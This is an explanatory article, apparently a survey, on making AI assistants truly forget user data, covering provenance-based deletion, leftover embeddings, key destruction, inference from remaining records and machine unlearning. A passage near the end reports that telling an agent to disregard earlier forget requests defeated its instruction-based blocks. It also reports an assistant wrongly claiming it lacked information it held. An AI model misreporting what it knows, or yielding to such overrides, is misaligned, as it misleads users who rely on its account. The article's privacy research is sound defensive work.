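A model with no memory can only guess, and the questions about authors were evidently easier to guess. DeLLM never scored more than 2.5 points above the model with no memory. With ordinary memory, GPT-5 nano's score on questions about the deleted authors rose from 89% to 95%. Ohrimenko suspects that the requests to forget repeated the facts, which moved them closer to the questions. DeLLM avoids this by not saving deletion requests in the history.

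DeLLM also kept the information it wasn't asked to delete. After deletion, accuracy on the remaining facts about people was 100% with both models, and accuracy on the remaining authors rose by six to nine points, perhaps because there was less irrelevant text to retrieve. Supplying only a few past messages lowered accuracy even before any deletion. On a set of ordinary conversations, DeLLM answered 79% of questions correctly with GPT-4.1 nano, compared with 84% when the model had the whole history.

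The obvious alternative is to delete every message whose meaning is close enough to the unwanted fact. Ohrimenko tried this on 20 of the invented people, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. Deleting everything that scored above 0.2 cut correct answers about the deleted facts to 9%, but also cut correct answers about the other facts from 100% to 86%. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required lowering the cutoff to 0.1, which left only 25.8% of the other answers correct. The right cutoff also depends on the material. A cutoff of 0.4 left about half the deleted facts answerable for the invented people, but only 18% in the ordinary conversations.

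DeLLM's near-perfect retention is partly due to the test's design. Users had typed the remaining facts themselves, and DeLLM doesn't treat a user's message as tainted, so the traversal could delete only the model's replies. An assistant that relies mainly on memories it wrote itself could lose much more. Each request also identified exactly what to delete, which is often hard to do in conversation. Disconnecting an email account avoids that problem, because the provider knows which emails came through the connector.

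### When a record has other support

*Stashbird* (Biringa, Yannul and colleagues, 2026) uses a more lenient rule. Its memory system breaks conversations into episodes and stores facts as short relations, each with a list of the episodes that support it. When a user deletes an episode, the system removes it from every list and deletes a relation only if that leaves its list empty.

Across 263 test deletions, Stashbird removed every unsupported relation and kept every supported one. Deleting everything connected to each deleted episode would also have removed 441 supported relations in one set of conversations and 40 in another, counting a relation once for each deletion that would have removed it. The researchers supplied the correct links between episodes and facts, so the test shows that the rule works when those links are accurate, but it doesn't show whether a live system would record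 them accurately.

Stashbird's rule works well for a short, separate fact. If Maya had also typed that she visits a clinic on Tuesdays, the provider could reasonably keep M1 because she had stated the fact herself. The rule works less well for S1. Because U1 supports S1, the rule would keep the line unchanged, even if its wording had picked up a hint of a medical appointment from M1. Rebuilding S1 from U1 removes that hint. Stashbird also leaves its running conversation summaries unchanged when it deletes an episode, although these records are the most likely to blend several sources.

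Many derived records can't be rebuilt after a deletion because no source for them remains. Zhao and colleagues restored 22.4% of the records eligible for repair after deletions in one set of tasks, but only 5.1% in another, where most records needed the deleted source.

Missing provenance is a greater danger than an imperfect rule. Zhao and colleagues tested six existing memory systems and found that 69.8% to 94.3% of affected records were still available after a source changed or disappeared. Their own system left none available, but its design ensures that result when it has every link. When they removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of affected records stayed available, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. One missing link can hide every record beyond it, so without the arrow from C1 to M1, the provider would miss both Maya's saved memory and the summary line.

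### Indexes, caches and backups

Deleting the text of M1 may leave its embedding behind. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and assistants use it to search for relevant memories. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues examined three common tools for storing embeddings. ChromaDB returned nothing when they asked for 500 deleted records, but all 500 embeddings were still in its index file. The type of FAISS index they tested had no delete function, and Weaviate's files grew after a deletion.

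An embedding isn't readable, but software can turn it back into approximate text. From the deleted embeddings of 1,000 invented clinical records, Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered the patient's surname in 49.9% of cases and the diagnosis in 28%. The same software recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until the researchers adapted it to medical writing. An attacker would need the stored files to do this, so for Maya the danger is a breach or a stolen backup. A leftover embedding wouldn't cause the assistant to mention the clinic.

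The provider should remove the entry from the index and then rebuild the index file. Rebuilding doesn't change earlier copies of the index, so those have to expire along with the other backups.

A memory product can also create new copies when it deletes a memory. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found that mem0's delete function writes the text of a deleted memory to a separate history file. In a small trial, they deleted three memories through mem0's normal controls. Afterward, no live memory mentioned the test's three secrets, but all three were still on disk. A provider needs to know every place its software writes to, including logs and history files, before it promises to delete anything.

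The provider should also discard any cache entry made from text that included E1 or a derived record. Caches may hold finished answers or the model's intermediate calculations, which providers save so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice.

Most providers can't easily edit one record inside an old backup, so they let the whole backup expire on a fixed schedule. Until then, the provider should keep a list of the ID numbers of deleted records, without their contents, and use it to remove those records from any backup it restores before the assistant can use the data. If backups last 30 days, the provider can't promise Maya that it will delete everything within seven days.

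### Destroying keys instead of copies

A provider can use encryption to make records in backups unreadable without editing the backups. If it encrypts each record with a different key and later destroys a record's key, nobody can read any copy of that record. But if the keys are independent of each other, destroying the key to E1 would leave C1 and M1 readable.

LinEra, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, solves this by making each derived record's key depend on the keys of the records it came from. It calculates the key for a source from a master secret and the source's identifying tag. For a derived record, it combines the keys of its sources with a new value from the master secret, using a function that nobody can practically reverse. In Maya's case:

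- key(C1) = H(key(E1), value(C1))
- key(M1) = H(key(C1), value(M1))
- key(S1) = H(key(M1), key(U1), value(S1))

To forget E1, LinEra changes the master secret so that it can produce every value except the one for E1. Without that value there is no key for C1, and therefore none for M1 or S1. I1 and D1 also lose their keys, but U1 stays readable. LinEra doesn't have to find any of the copies, and even someone who later stole every file, every backup and the current master secret couldn't read them.

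Ameur and colleagues tested this with canaries, invented facts that nobody could guess, such as a door code paired with a made-up name. They planted 35 in long conversations, had a small model write memories from them, and then deleted the messages containing the canaries. An attacker with every file and the current keys recovered something about all 35 after ordinary deletion and about 22 when each record had a separate key. With LinEra, the attacker recovered nothing. When a larger model wrote the memories, 70 of 71 canaries leaked after ordinary deletion, 67 with separate keys and none with LinEra.

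These results depend on a strict provenance rule: like DeLLM, LinEra counts everything in the context as a source of the new memory. The researchers also tested a looser rule that counted only the three items most similar to the new memory. It preserved more memories but revealed the topics of 3 of the 35 canaries, and of 13 of the 71 with the larger model.

Destroying a key is permanent, so the provider has to wait until Maya's week to undo has passed and use a filter to keep M1 out of retrieval in the meantime. If she decides to keep C1 and D1, the provider must save them again under new keys that don't depend on E1 before destroying the key, or she will lose both.

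Even with a better design, destroying keys also wouldn't affect a trained model, copies that left the system earlier, or facts that unrelated records still reveal. LinEra also leaves the provenance graph unencrypted, so an attacker could see, for example, that a deleted record had led to five others, though not what any of them contained.

### How much memory complete deletion costs

In the test with the small model, Ameur and colleagues found that forgetting a random 1% of conversation turns under the strict rule erased 74.8% of all derived memories. The model had read older summaries while summarising whole sessions, so each memory depended, directly or indirectly, on an average of 167 turns and was erased if any one of them was forgotten.

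A simple formula explains most of the loss. If a memory depends on *f* turns and the user forgets a random share *p* of all turns, the memory survives with probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f*. When *p* is 1%, a memory that depends on four turns has a 96% chance of surviving, while one that depends on 167 turns has a chance of about 19%.

Forgetting a turn erases far fewer memories when the model writes each memory from fewer turns. On two of the conversations, the researchers had the same model write memories from four turns at a time, without reading earlier memories. Forgetting 1% of turns then erased 3.9% of memories, compared with 64.4% when the model summarised whole sessions. With the larger model, on all ten conversations in the collection, the figure fell from 73.0% to 3.8%.

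The narrow window also improved answers. Before any deletion, the larger model scored 31.8 with four-turn windows and 27.8 with whole sessions, on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with the correct answer. Four-turn windows required more calls to the model, 214 instead of 38 on the two conversations, though each call was shorter. They also made the models more likely to copy a secret verbatim into a memory, so a provider that narrows the window without tracking provenance could make leaks worse.

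The assistant can recover much of what it loses by rewriting memories from the turns that remain. When the larger model summarised whole sessions, forgetting 1% of turns cut its score from 27.8 to 13.8, and rewriting the summaries of the affected sessions brought it back to 27.9. This took 19 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, which is reasonable for an occasional disconnection, but the assistant would be noticeably worse until the rewriting finished.

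Disconnecting a mailbox could involve far more than 1% of turns. When the researchers deleted 10% of turns, the larger model lost 99.6% of its memories with whole sessions and 32.7% with four-turn windows. Maya might lose less, because the researchers chose turns at random and her mail probably appears in a limited number of conversations. But if the assistant includes recent messages or a memory summary in every context, the deletion can affect more memories. mem0 shows its memory writer the last ten messages, and in a trial with 60 messages, only three of 130 memories survived after the researchers deleted the messages that contained secrets.

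Keeping the user's own messages searchable makes these losses less serious. Ameur and colleagues measured how often a search found material from the right session after forgetting 1% of turns. The success rate fell from 63.2% to 18.9% when only derived memories were searchable, but only from 79.5% to 70.2% when the original turns were searchable too. Access to the original turns probably also explains much of DeLLM's good retention, and it is a strong reason to store U1 as a separate record instead of relying on S1 to preserve what Maya typed.

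### Replaying a task that is still running

Maya might disconnect her mail while the assistant is halfway through a long task. By then it may have written a plan and a progress summary with the clinic's email in its context, and deleting M1 from the memory store would not change either of them.

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires the assistant to behave, after the deletion, exactly as if it had never read the email. The method finds the step at which the email arrived, restores the assistant's state from just before it, and reruns the task from there without the email. If the email arrived at step τ of a task that has reached step *T*, this takes *T* − τ + 1 steps, so an email that arrived at step 31 of 40 would require ten. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, no exact method can use fewer steps if it can only read saved states and rerun steps.

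They compared this with simpler methods on small open models. Deleting the stored memory made no difference to leakage. Telling the model to forget looked better at first, but when they asked six questions, including one about what it had been told to forget, the information leaked in all 90 test episodes.

In another test, closer to Maya's situation, a user ruled out one of two similar providers and later revoked that preference. When the original statement was removed but the assistant's own notes were kept, the assistant still avoided that provider in 80% of episodes. A version that had never seen the preference avoided it in 32% of episodes, by chance or habit, and the version that used replay did so at the same rate. The assistant never stated its reason, so searching its replies for the deleted text would have found nothing. Maya's assistant could similarly keep Tuesday mornings free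 without mentioning a clinic.

Replay matched a complete restart in these tests while recomputing as little as one-ninth of the text. It also did better than deleting the original and everything derived from it. Deletion stopped the leaks too, but it removed plans and notes the assistant would have had anyway, so the assistant's later actions differed from the twin's.

Replay is much less useful for Maya's old chats, because her later messages responded to what the assistant had told her. She might have typed something different if it had never read the email. Yao and colleagues exclude both that case and actions with outside effects, such as sending D1 to her employer, from their guarantee. The provider should use replay for a task in progress, and closure with rebuilding for records already in storage.

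### Decisions to make before the assistant reads any mail

Most of these methods depend on information that the provider can't reconstruct later. Ding and colleagues point out that a system that summarizes its records without tracking the sources destroys the links needed to trace what must be deleted. Without finer records, only items the assistant wrote before reading an email are certain to be free of its influence, as Yao and colleagues prove for a running session. In Maya's case, the provider would have to either delete everything the assistant wrote after first reading her mail or guess which records were affected.

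So the provider should record provenance every time the assistant writes something. The software that assembles the context should do this, since it has the full list of what the model received. Asking the model which sources it used would be less reliable. So would picking the most similar sources, a method that let the topics of some canaries leak. Each entry should also identify the connector and the permission in force, so that the provider can find everything affected when the user disconnects that connector. Any tool that reads memory by another route has to log its reads in the same way.

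Developers should also decide early how much text to include in each context, because this determines how much a later deletion will destroy. Adding the memory summary to every conversation is convenient, but it makes almost every record depend on the others. A better default is to retrieve only a few relevant records, write memories from short stretches of conversation, and store one fact per memory. This may slightly worsen answers to questions that need a broad view of someone's life, as DeLLM's results on ordinary conversations suggest.

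If the provider wants to erase data by destroying keys, it has to encrypt records before the first backup, since encrypting them later doesn't protect copies already made. It should keep the master secret apart from the backups, because an old copy of the secret would make the deleted records readable again. It also needs to check any memory product it buys, particularly whether the product enforces its revocation marks and whether its delete function removes the text.

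Even a careful provider shouldn't promise complete deletion. Nguyen and colleagues consider it an open question how reliably memory systems extend deletions to derived records. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion about guarantees covering summaries, indexes, backups and model weights together. The steps above don't change the weights, so the simplest precaution is to use the same provenance records to keep C1 and every other answer written from connected mail out of the training data.

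## Inferences that other records still support

Closure deletes I1, the inference that Maya is having fertility treatment, because the assistant wrote it from the clinic's email. But the assistant may be able to reach the same conclusion from records she never withdrew. Suppose that she also typed these two messages:

| Label | What Maya asked | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| U2 | Whether she can drink alcohol while taking letrozole | Letrozole is mainly a breast cancer drug, though doctors also prescribe it to bring on ovulation |
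| U3 | How much notice her employer needs for parental leave | She may be pregnant, adopting or comparing employers |

Neither message mentions fertility treatment, but together they make it a likely explanation. Tracing recorded derivations from E1 won't find either message, because neither came from that email. The provider could therefore carry out every deletion correctly, and the assistant could still bring up fertility treatment a week later, which would look to Maya like a failed deletion.

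In *MemLeak*, Wang and Zhang (2026) deleted 300 facts from the profiles of invented people and asked a model to work them out from what remained. It recovered 18.3% from the other written facts, and none when it had nothing to read. It also recovered 12.0% from pictures, even after the researchers had deleted every picture attached to the fact. In one case, it used pictures that included a dive watch and a coral reef to work out that someone liked diving in warm tropical water. The remaining text didn't reveal 47% of the facts recovered from pictures, so a provider that checked only text would miss them.

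### What it takes to forget a secret

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, built a benchmark to test whether an assistant's memory still supports a secret after the user asks it to forget. They designed 456 secrets by hand and used a language model only to phrase the dialogue. The secrets appear in 15 long conversations, each covering one to three months and averaging 2,893 turns. For every secret, the researchers marked four things:

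- the disclosure, meaning the turns that state the secret
- the evidence, about eight turns that support it without stating it
- the sufficient sets, which are the smallest combinations of evidence that imply it
- about 27 distractors, which resemble the evidence but don't support the secret

A secret has 16 sufficient sets on average, each containing two to five turns. To make the assistant forget it, a deletion has to remove the disclosure and at least one turn from every sufficient set. If *D* is the disclosure, 𝒮 is the collection of sufficient sets and *X* is everything deleted, the condition is:

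*D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every *S* in 𝒮

A cut is a group of evidence turns that contains at least one turn from every set sufficient to infer the secret, and the minimal cut is the smallest such group. Minimal cuts in MemCut average three turns and never exceed five, so forgetting a secret doesn't require deleting all the evidence for it.

In Maya's case, the disclosure is I1, the only record that states the treatment. Suppose she chose to keep C1, the chat answer about her appointment, and the clinic's name in it suggests women's health. There are then two sufficient sets. U2 and U3 together imply the treatment, and so do C1 and U2, because a women's clinic makes the breast cancer explanation less likely. The table shows what happens if the provider deletes one more record along with I1.

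| Also deleted | U2 and U3 | C1 and U2 | Can the assistant still infer the treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Intact | Intact | Yes |
| U3, about parental leave | Broken | Intact | Yes |
| C1, the chat answer | Intact | Broken | Yes |
| U2, about letrozole | Broken | Broken | No |

The minimal cut is U2 alone. If Maya had let the provider delete C1, only the first set would remain, and deleting either of her messages would leave the inference unsupported.

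Real inferences are rarely this clear-cut. U2 and U3 make the treatment likely without proving it, and a third hint that means little by itself might still matter. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* that a system that treats every dependency as all or nothing will either delete too much or ignore weak clues that add up.

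### Why forgetting can look better than it is

MemCut measures how often the model correctly answers a question about the secret under two conditions. For native recovery, the assistant's own search supplies the records, so the result reflects what the assistant is likely to find. For residual recovery, MemCut skips the search and gives the same model every surviving record that came from the evidence or the disclosure, to measure what the assistant's memory still supports.

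The questions are multiple choice, with wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail. The model may decline to answer, and the researchers count a success only if it chooses correctly with the options in both orders. In their checks, a model recovered 96–99% of secrets from the combined evidence, but none from the best single piece of it, and none from the rest of the conversation after they removed the evidence and disclosure.

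The researchers tested five memory designs with four models each. In every test, they deleted the disclosure and everything derived from it. In two further tests, they deleted ten more turns. One test removed the ten that the assistant's search ranked highest for the request, and the other removed ten that a model picked from the top twenty. The table gives the range across all 20 combinations.

| What the researchers deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
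|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48–96% | 94–100% |
| The disclosure | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| The disclosure and the ten highest-ranked turns | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| The disclosure and ten turns chosen by a model | 4–33% | 39–76% |

Ten extra deletions were enough to remove all the evidence for any secret, but even the model-guided method left at least 39% of secrets recoverable.

Someone who tested only the assistant's answers would get a much better impression. For example, one system stored every turn word for word and used a DeepSeek model. After model-guided deletion, its native recovery was 10.3%, so it appeared to have forgotten about nine secrets in ten. Its residual recovery was 44.3%. Zhang and colleagues call the gap, as a share of residual recovery, the hidden-risk share:

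(44.3 − 10.3) / 44.3 ≈ 77%

Ordinary questioning missed about three quarters of the secrets that the same model could still infer. In all 20 combinations, the hidden-risk share was higher after model-guided deletion than before any deletion.

The assistant uses the same search to find records to delete and to answer questions. Evidence that the search tends to miss will survive the deletion, so the assistant will probably miss it again when someone tests whether it has forgotten. A better search, a differently worded question or a model that can read the whole history might still find it.

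A poor search can make a system look better at forgetting. Two of the designs stored identical text, but one retrieved single turns and the other whole sessions. After the researchers deleted the disclosure, native recovery was 57–60% with single turns and 17–29% with whole sessions, while residual recovery was 96–99% with both.

Maya's records could produce the same effect. If she keeps C1, the provider by default won't use it in her other conversations, so the assistant would seem to have forgotten the clinic even though the answer remained in her history.

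### Why the cleanup misses evidence

Zhang and colleagues considered whether ten deletions were too few, whether the model chose badly, or whether the search never offered it the right turns. They varied the number of candidates and deletions on 144 of the secrets. These are the results for the word-for-word store with the DeepSeek model:

| Turns deleted | Deleted turns that weren't evidence | Residual recovery |
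|---|---|---|
| Ten chosen from 20 candidates | 5.5 | 52.1% |
| All 20 candidates | 15.5 | 50.7% |
| Ten chosen from 60 candidates | 4.5 | 39.6% |

Deleting twice as many turns barely helped and removed ten more turns unrelated to the secret. Searching more widely helped much more and did slightly less damage. The main problem was that half the evidence was missing from the list of candidates.

For example, suppose a user asks the assistant to "forget that the firm we hired belongs to our CFO's wife." A contract and a note show that the company hired Arden Advisory, and a filing and a letter show that Nina Shah owns Arden. A dinner and an anniversary booking show that she is married to Ravi Shah, and a staff list and the same note identify him as the CFO. Inferring the secret requires a record for each of these four links, so deleting both records for any one link would prevent the inference.

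The search compared the wording of these records with the request and ranked them from 3rd to 141st. Some irrelevant records, such as a booking at the Arden Hotel, resembled the request more closely than much of the evidence did. The top 20 included only two pieces of evidence, one for the hiring and one for the ownership. The model correctly deleted both, but the other record for each link remained, so the secret could still be inferred. The model found and deleted both records of the marriage only when it had 50 candidates.

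Breaking only some of a secret's sufficient sets therefore does little to protect it. With 60 candidates, the model broke an average of 92–93% of each secret's sufficient sets in two of the memory designs, but residual recovery was 31–40%. Secrets that depended on a chain of people or organisations were the hardest to remove after cleanup, although they needed the fewest deletions. Zhang and colleagues suggest following names from record to record instead of comparing wording, but they haven't tested this as a deletion method.

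Maya's messages pose the same difficulty. A search for "fertility treatment" might find her question about letrozole, but it could easily rank her question about parental leave below every other health question she has asked.

MemCut doesn't show how often real users' records contain such trails, because the researchers gave every secret one. Its residual measure also gives the model the relevant records, whereas someone with a copy of the whole store would first have to find them. A multiple-choice question tests whether the model can confirm a suspicion, which is easier than thinking of fertility treatment unprompted. The 18.3% in MemLeak may be closer to an ordinary rate, though MemLeak also used invented people. MemCut is much stronger evidence that an assistant's failure to answer doesn't prove it has forgotten.

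### Deleting records until the inference fails

The provider could find Maya's minimal cut and delete it, but that would mean deleting U2, a question she typed herself about a medicine she may still be taking, because she disconnected her mail. The assistant might still make a sensitive guess about her. It would still have a women's clinic and a question about parental leave, and might conclude from them that she is pregnant.

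The damage can be much wider in a large store. Wang and Zhang had a model search the remaining pictures for clues to each deleted fact. Removing the pictures it flagged cut recovery of the deleted facts from 12.0% to 2.0%, but it meant losing 21% of the remaining pictures.

Deletions can also reveal information. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of a company hiding an employee's salary band. If team and job title predict only the higher bands, the system may delete those details only for well-paid staff, and anyone who notices the gaps can guess who is well paid. Someone who knew how Maya's provider chose what to delete could draw a similar conclusion from a missing message about medicine.

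A cut can also stop working if Maya mentions letrozole again next month, because the inference becomes possible again. To prevent that, the provider would have to keep the information it was supposed to delete and check new messages against it.

A provider that deletes extra records needs a rule for when to stop. *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) proposes that after a deletion, nobody should be able to infer more about the deleted item than they could just before it was stored. For example, a database holds Alice's area code, 949, and later adds that she lives in Irvine, where the code must be 714 or 949. Under this rule, deleting the code requires deleting the city too. If the city was stored before the code, it can stay, because it had already narrowed the code to those two possibilities.

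On five datasets, this rule required few extra deletions on average, but the researchers started with a list of the dependencies in each database. No such list exists for someone's conversations. The rule would also make the outcome depend on when Maya wrote her messages. The provider could keep both U2 and U3 if she typed them before the clinic's email arrived, but would have to delete one if she typed them afterwards.

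A better test for a disconnected account is what the assistant would do if it had never read the mail. Yao and colleagues apply this test to a running task, and *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies it to trained models. By that standard, the assistant can keep U2 and U3 no matter when Maya wrote them, along with any conclusion they support without her mail.

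The mail may still have influenced what Maya typed. She might have asked about letrozole only because the assistant had mentioned it in a summary of another email from the clinic. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) acknowledges that users' own actions can create dependencies that a company cannot track. The provider can trace a direct reply to such a summary, but not a question she asks three days later.

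### Blocking the topic

The provider could stop the assistant from concluding or mentioning that Maya is having fertility treatment, instead of deleting anything more. But the rule would have to identify what it forbids. An entry reading "Maya: fertility treatment" would contain everything that I1 did, and the provider would have to keep it indefinitely.

*GUARD* (2025), a method for making a trained model withhold certain information, has to keep the data the model is supposed to forget. When a question seems to concern that data, the software looks up the most similar question in it, takes the forbidden words from that question's answer, and steers the model away from them.

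Disguising the entry doesn't help much. The provider could store a scrambled code computed from the words "fertility treatment", but the code for "IVF" would be different, so the block would miss it. An attacker could also compute the codes for a few hundred common treatments and see which one matched. An embedding would match similar phrases but, like the leftover embeddings of deleted records, could reveal what the entry says.

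The provider could avoid keeping a secret about Maya by applying the same block to everyone, such as a ban on inferences about reproductive health. But a block that broad would sometimes stop the assistant from helping. If Maya asked whether letrozole might explain her headaches, the assistant would need to consider why she was taking it.

Cong and colleagues call this the suppression-scope dilemma. A narrow block misses paraphrases, while a broad one suppresses answers that the remaining evidence supports. They also prove a minimum cost for blocking too much. Let *ρ* be the probability that a model without the withdrawn data would give one of the blocked answers, and let *α* be the highest probability the block allows. If *α* is smaller than *ρ*, then:

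error ≥ *ρ* − *α*

The error is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. Suppose U2 and U3 alone would lead the assistant to infer fertility treatment 60% of the time, and the block reduces this to 5%. The error would then be at least 55 percentage points. The proof concerns trained models, but the same arithmetic applies to an assistant reading stored messages.

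Blocks that rely on instructions are also easy to get around. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, 13 of the 135 requests concerned an inference that nobody had stated, such as how long the user had lived at their address. An assistant could comply by suppressing the inference or deleting its sources. One system kept the whole conversation in its context and was expected to follow the request. When the researchers told it to disregard earlier requests to forget, it passed only 10% of tests with one model and 25% with another. With the second model, it also often answered "I don't have that information" to questions about facts the user had never asked it to forget.

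### Allowing the inference without storing it

The assistant could instead infer the treatment again when Maya's question calls for it, without saving the result as a new I1. If she asks about letrozole and headaches, it can consider fertility treatment as one possible reason for the prescription. Because the guess isn't saved, it couldn't appear in an unrelated conversation about her job.

*What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) also separates storing information from using it. Its system keeps an old observation but ignores it when it isn't relevant to the current answer. That works well for an outdated address, which someone may need for the record. A guess about Maya's health is better handled the opposite way, by letting the assistant consider the possibility but keep no record of it.

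The rule is harder to enforce because a reply that mentions fertility treatment stays in the chat history, where the assistant could turn it into a saved memory. The provider can prevent this with a general filter for health inferences, which doesn't require a list of what Maya withdrew. The drawback is that she may have to explain her situation again each time, unless she asks the assistant to remember it.

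Allowing fresh inferences could also let the provider keep I1 by arguing that U2 and U3 would have led to the same conclusion anyway. The provider should have to delete I1 first, then let the assistant draw a new inference without I1 or the mail in its context. Otherwise, the assistant might treat two ambiguous messages as confirmation of something it already believed. If it reaches the same conclusion again, the provenance should list only U2 and U3 as sources.

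After Maya disconnects her mail, the best default is for the provider to delete I1, keep both messages, and store no new inference about her health without her agreement. She withdrew the assistant's access to one source, and she probably expects it to still understand what she types.

The provider should do more if Maya explicitly asks the assistant to forget that she is having fertility treatment, because she then wants the fact gone wherever it came from. It should search well beyond the closest matches, show her C1, U2 and U3, and let her decide which to delete. Even though U2 is the minimal cut, the provider shouldn't delete it without asking, since she may need the answer about alcohol more than she minds the assistant being able to guess that she is having treatment.

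## Data that has reached the model's weights

When the assistant reads Maya's mail, the model's weights (its parameters) don't change. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to test deletion. It keeps the weights fixed, so a secret that comes back after its record is deleted must have survived somewhere in the assistant's memory.

The weights change only when the provider trains a model, perhaps months later, on conversations, feedback or summaries. Several providers' policies allow that material to include C1, the answer quoting Maya's appointment. Once a model has trained on C1, the provider can't search the weights for it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can delete a single training example from a model the way they could delete an entry from a database.

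### What the model should be like afterwards

The ideal result is the model that the provider would have had if it had trained on everything except C1. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only for methods that aim at this result. Two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical weights, so a common definition compares probabilities. For any set *R* of possible models:

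Pr[unlearned model is in *R*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in *R*] + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, any outcome is at most about 11% more likely under one procedure than under the other.

The retrained model may still answer some questions about the deleted data correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of one example by how much more likely a model is to get it right after training on it. Suppose someone asks which weekday Maya visits her clinic. A model trained on C1 answers "Tuesday" 90% of the time, and a model trained without it guesses "Tuesday" 20% of the time. C1's memorisation score is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and unlearning should bring the model back to 20%, not to zero. Anyone who asked often enough would notice if the model never answered "Tuesday".

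The score may also be close to zero, because C1 was one answer among many millions, and then the provider has nothing to remove. But unusual examples tend to affect the weights more than typical ones, and to measure the score directly, the provider would have to train other models without C1.

### Retraining all or part of the model

Retraining from scratch without C1 meets the definition exactly, but few providers could afford to do it for every user who disconnects an account. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced a cheaper method called SISA. The provider divides the training data into shards and trains one model on each, without letting the models exchange anything. It also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the model before adding the next. To answer a question, the system combines the models' outputs.

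Suppose that a provider has a million chats in 20 shards, each with ten slices of 5,000. Training on one slice once costs one unit, and each stage makes a single pass over all the slices added so far. The cost of one shard is:

1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units

All 20 shards cost 1,100 units. If C1 is in the seventh slice of its shard, the provider goes back to the model it saved before adding that slice, removes C1 and repeats the last four stages:

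7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 34 units, or about 3% of the original cost

Most of this saving disappears when many people withdraw data at once. If 20 people each withdraw one randomly placed chat, the provider can expect to retrain about 64% of its shards. With 100 people, it would retrain almost all of them. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also points out this limit.

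*To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) notes that the provider can reduce the computation needed to remove data if it knows in advance which data people are likely to withdraw. Chats that draw on connected accounts are an obvious candidate. If they all fitted into the last slice of one shard, the provider could remove any number of them with ten units of computation, less than 1% of the original amount.

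SISA has had little effect on large language models. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that SISA stays accurate on simple tasks but has to be combined with other techniques on complex ones. Bogen and colleagues add that a provider has to build methods like SISA into training from the start, so it can't apply them to an existing model. They also say these methods remain very expensive for generative AI.

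Differential privacy is another precaution that a provider has to take before training. It adds enough randomness that no single record can change the result much. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that such a model already meets the definition above for one deleted record, so the provider wouldn't have to do anything. The guarantee weakens as more records are deleted, because ε becomes *k*ε for *k* records. If ε is 0.1 and Maya withdraws 30 chats, ε becomes 3, and the probabilities could differ by a factor of about 20.

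Even perfect retraining can expose other users' data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for some computations that are safe when nobody can delete anything, an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by requesting deletions. The paper doesn't demonstrate the attack on a language model, but the finding is a reason not to retrain immediately after each deletion request and publish the resulting model.

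### Pushing the model away from the data

Most methods for large language models start with the trained model and train it a little more. They use the loss, a measure of how unlikely the model finds a given text. Ordinary training lowers the loss on every example. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, the data to be removed. This can easily ruin the model, so gradient difference also trains on a retain set of data to keep. It maximises:

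loss on the forget set − *λ* × loss on the retain set

A larger *λ* protects the rest of the model more strongly. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler variant of gradient ascent that treats the unwanted answers as examples to avoid. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know", or disrupt how it processes the unwanted subject internally.

Yoon and colleagues would call most of these methods suppression, refusal or obfuscation, because changing a model's outputs doesn't establish that the model matches a retrained one. Researchers have to measure whether a method comes close to retraining.

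### What TOFU and MUSE measure

TOFU and MUSE are the two benchmarks that researchers use most for removing specific training data from language models. TOFU has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, 20 for each, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026). Because the authors are invented, a model's earlier training contains nothing about them, so researchers first train the facts in and then try to remove some of them. They also train a second model only on the authors they want to keep. TOFU's main score compares this model with the one that had facts removed, based on how much more probability each assigns to right answers than to wrong ones.

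MUSE uses news articles and books to test whether a model can still reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. *SoK* (2025) considers MUSE more comprehensive because it also tests larger deletions and repeated requests. Only some of MUSE's measures use a retrained model for comparison. For reproduced text and factual answers, MUSE treats a lower score as better, so a model that refuses every question does well.

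The scores published with the two benchmarks are now out of date. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared three of TOFU's original methods with five others, giving each 27 attempts to find good settings. The table shows some of the results on TOFU, where higher is better. Privacy measures how closely a model matches the retrained one when someone tries to tell whether the forgotten data was used in training.

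| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the data | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU, which scrambles internal processing | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference, from the original TOFU | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

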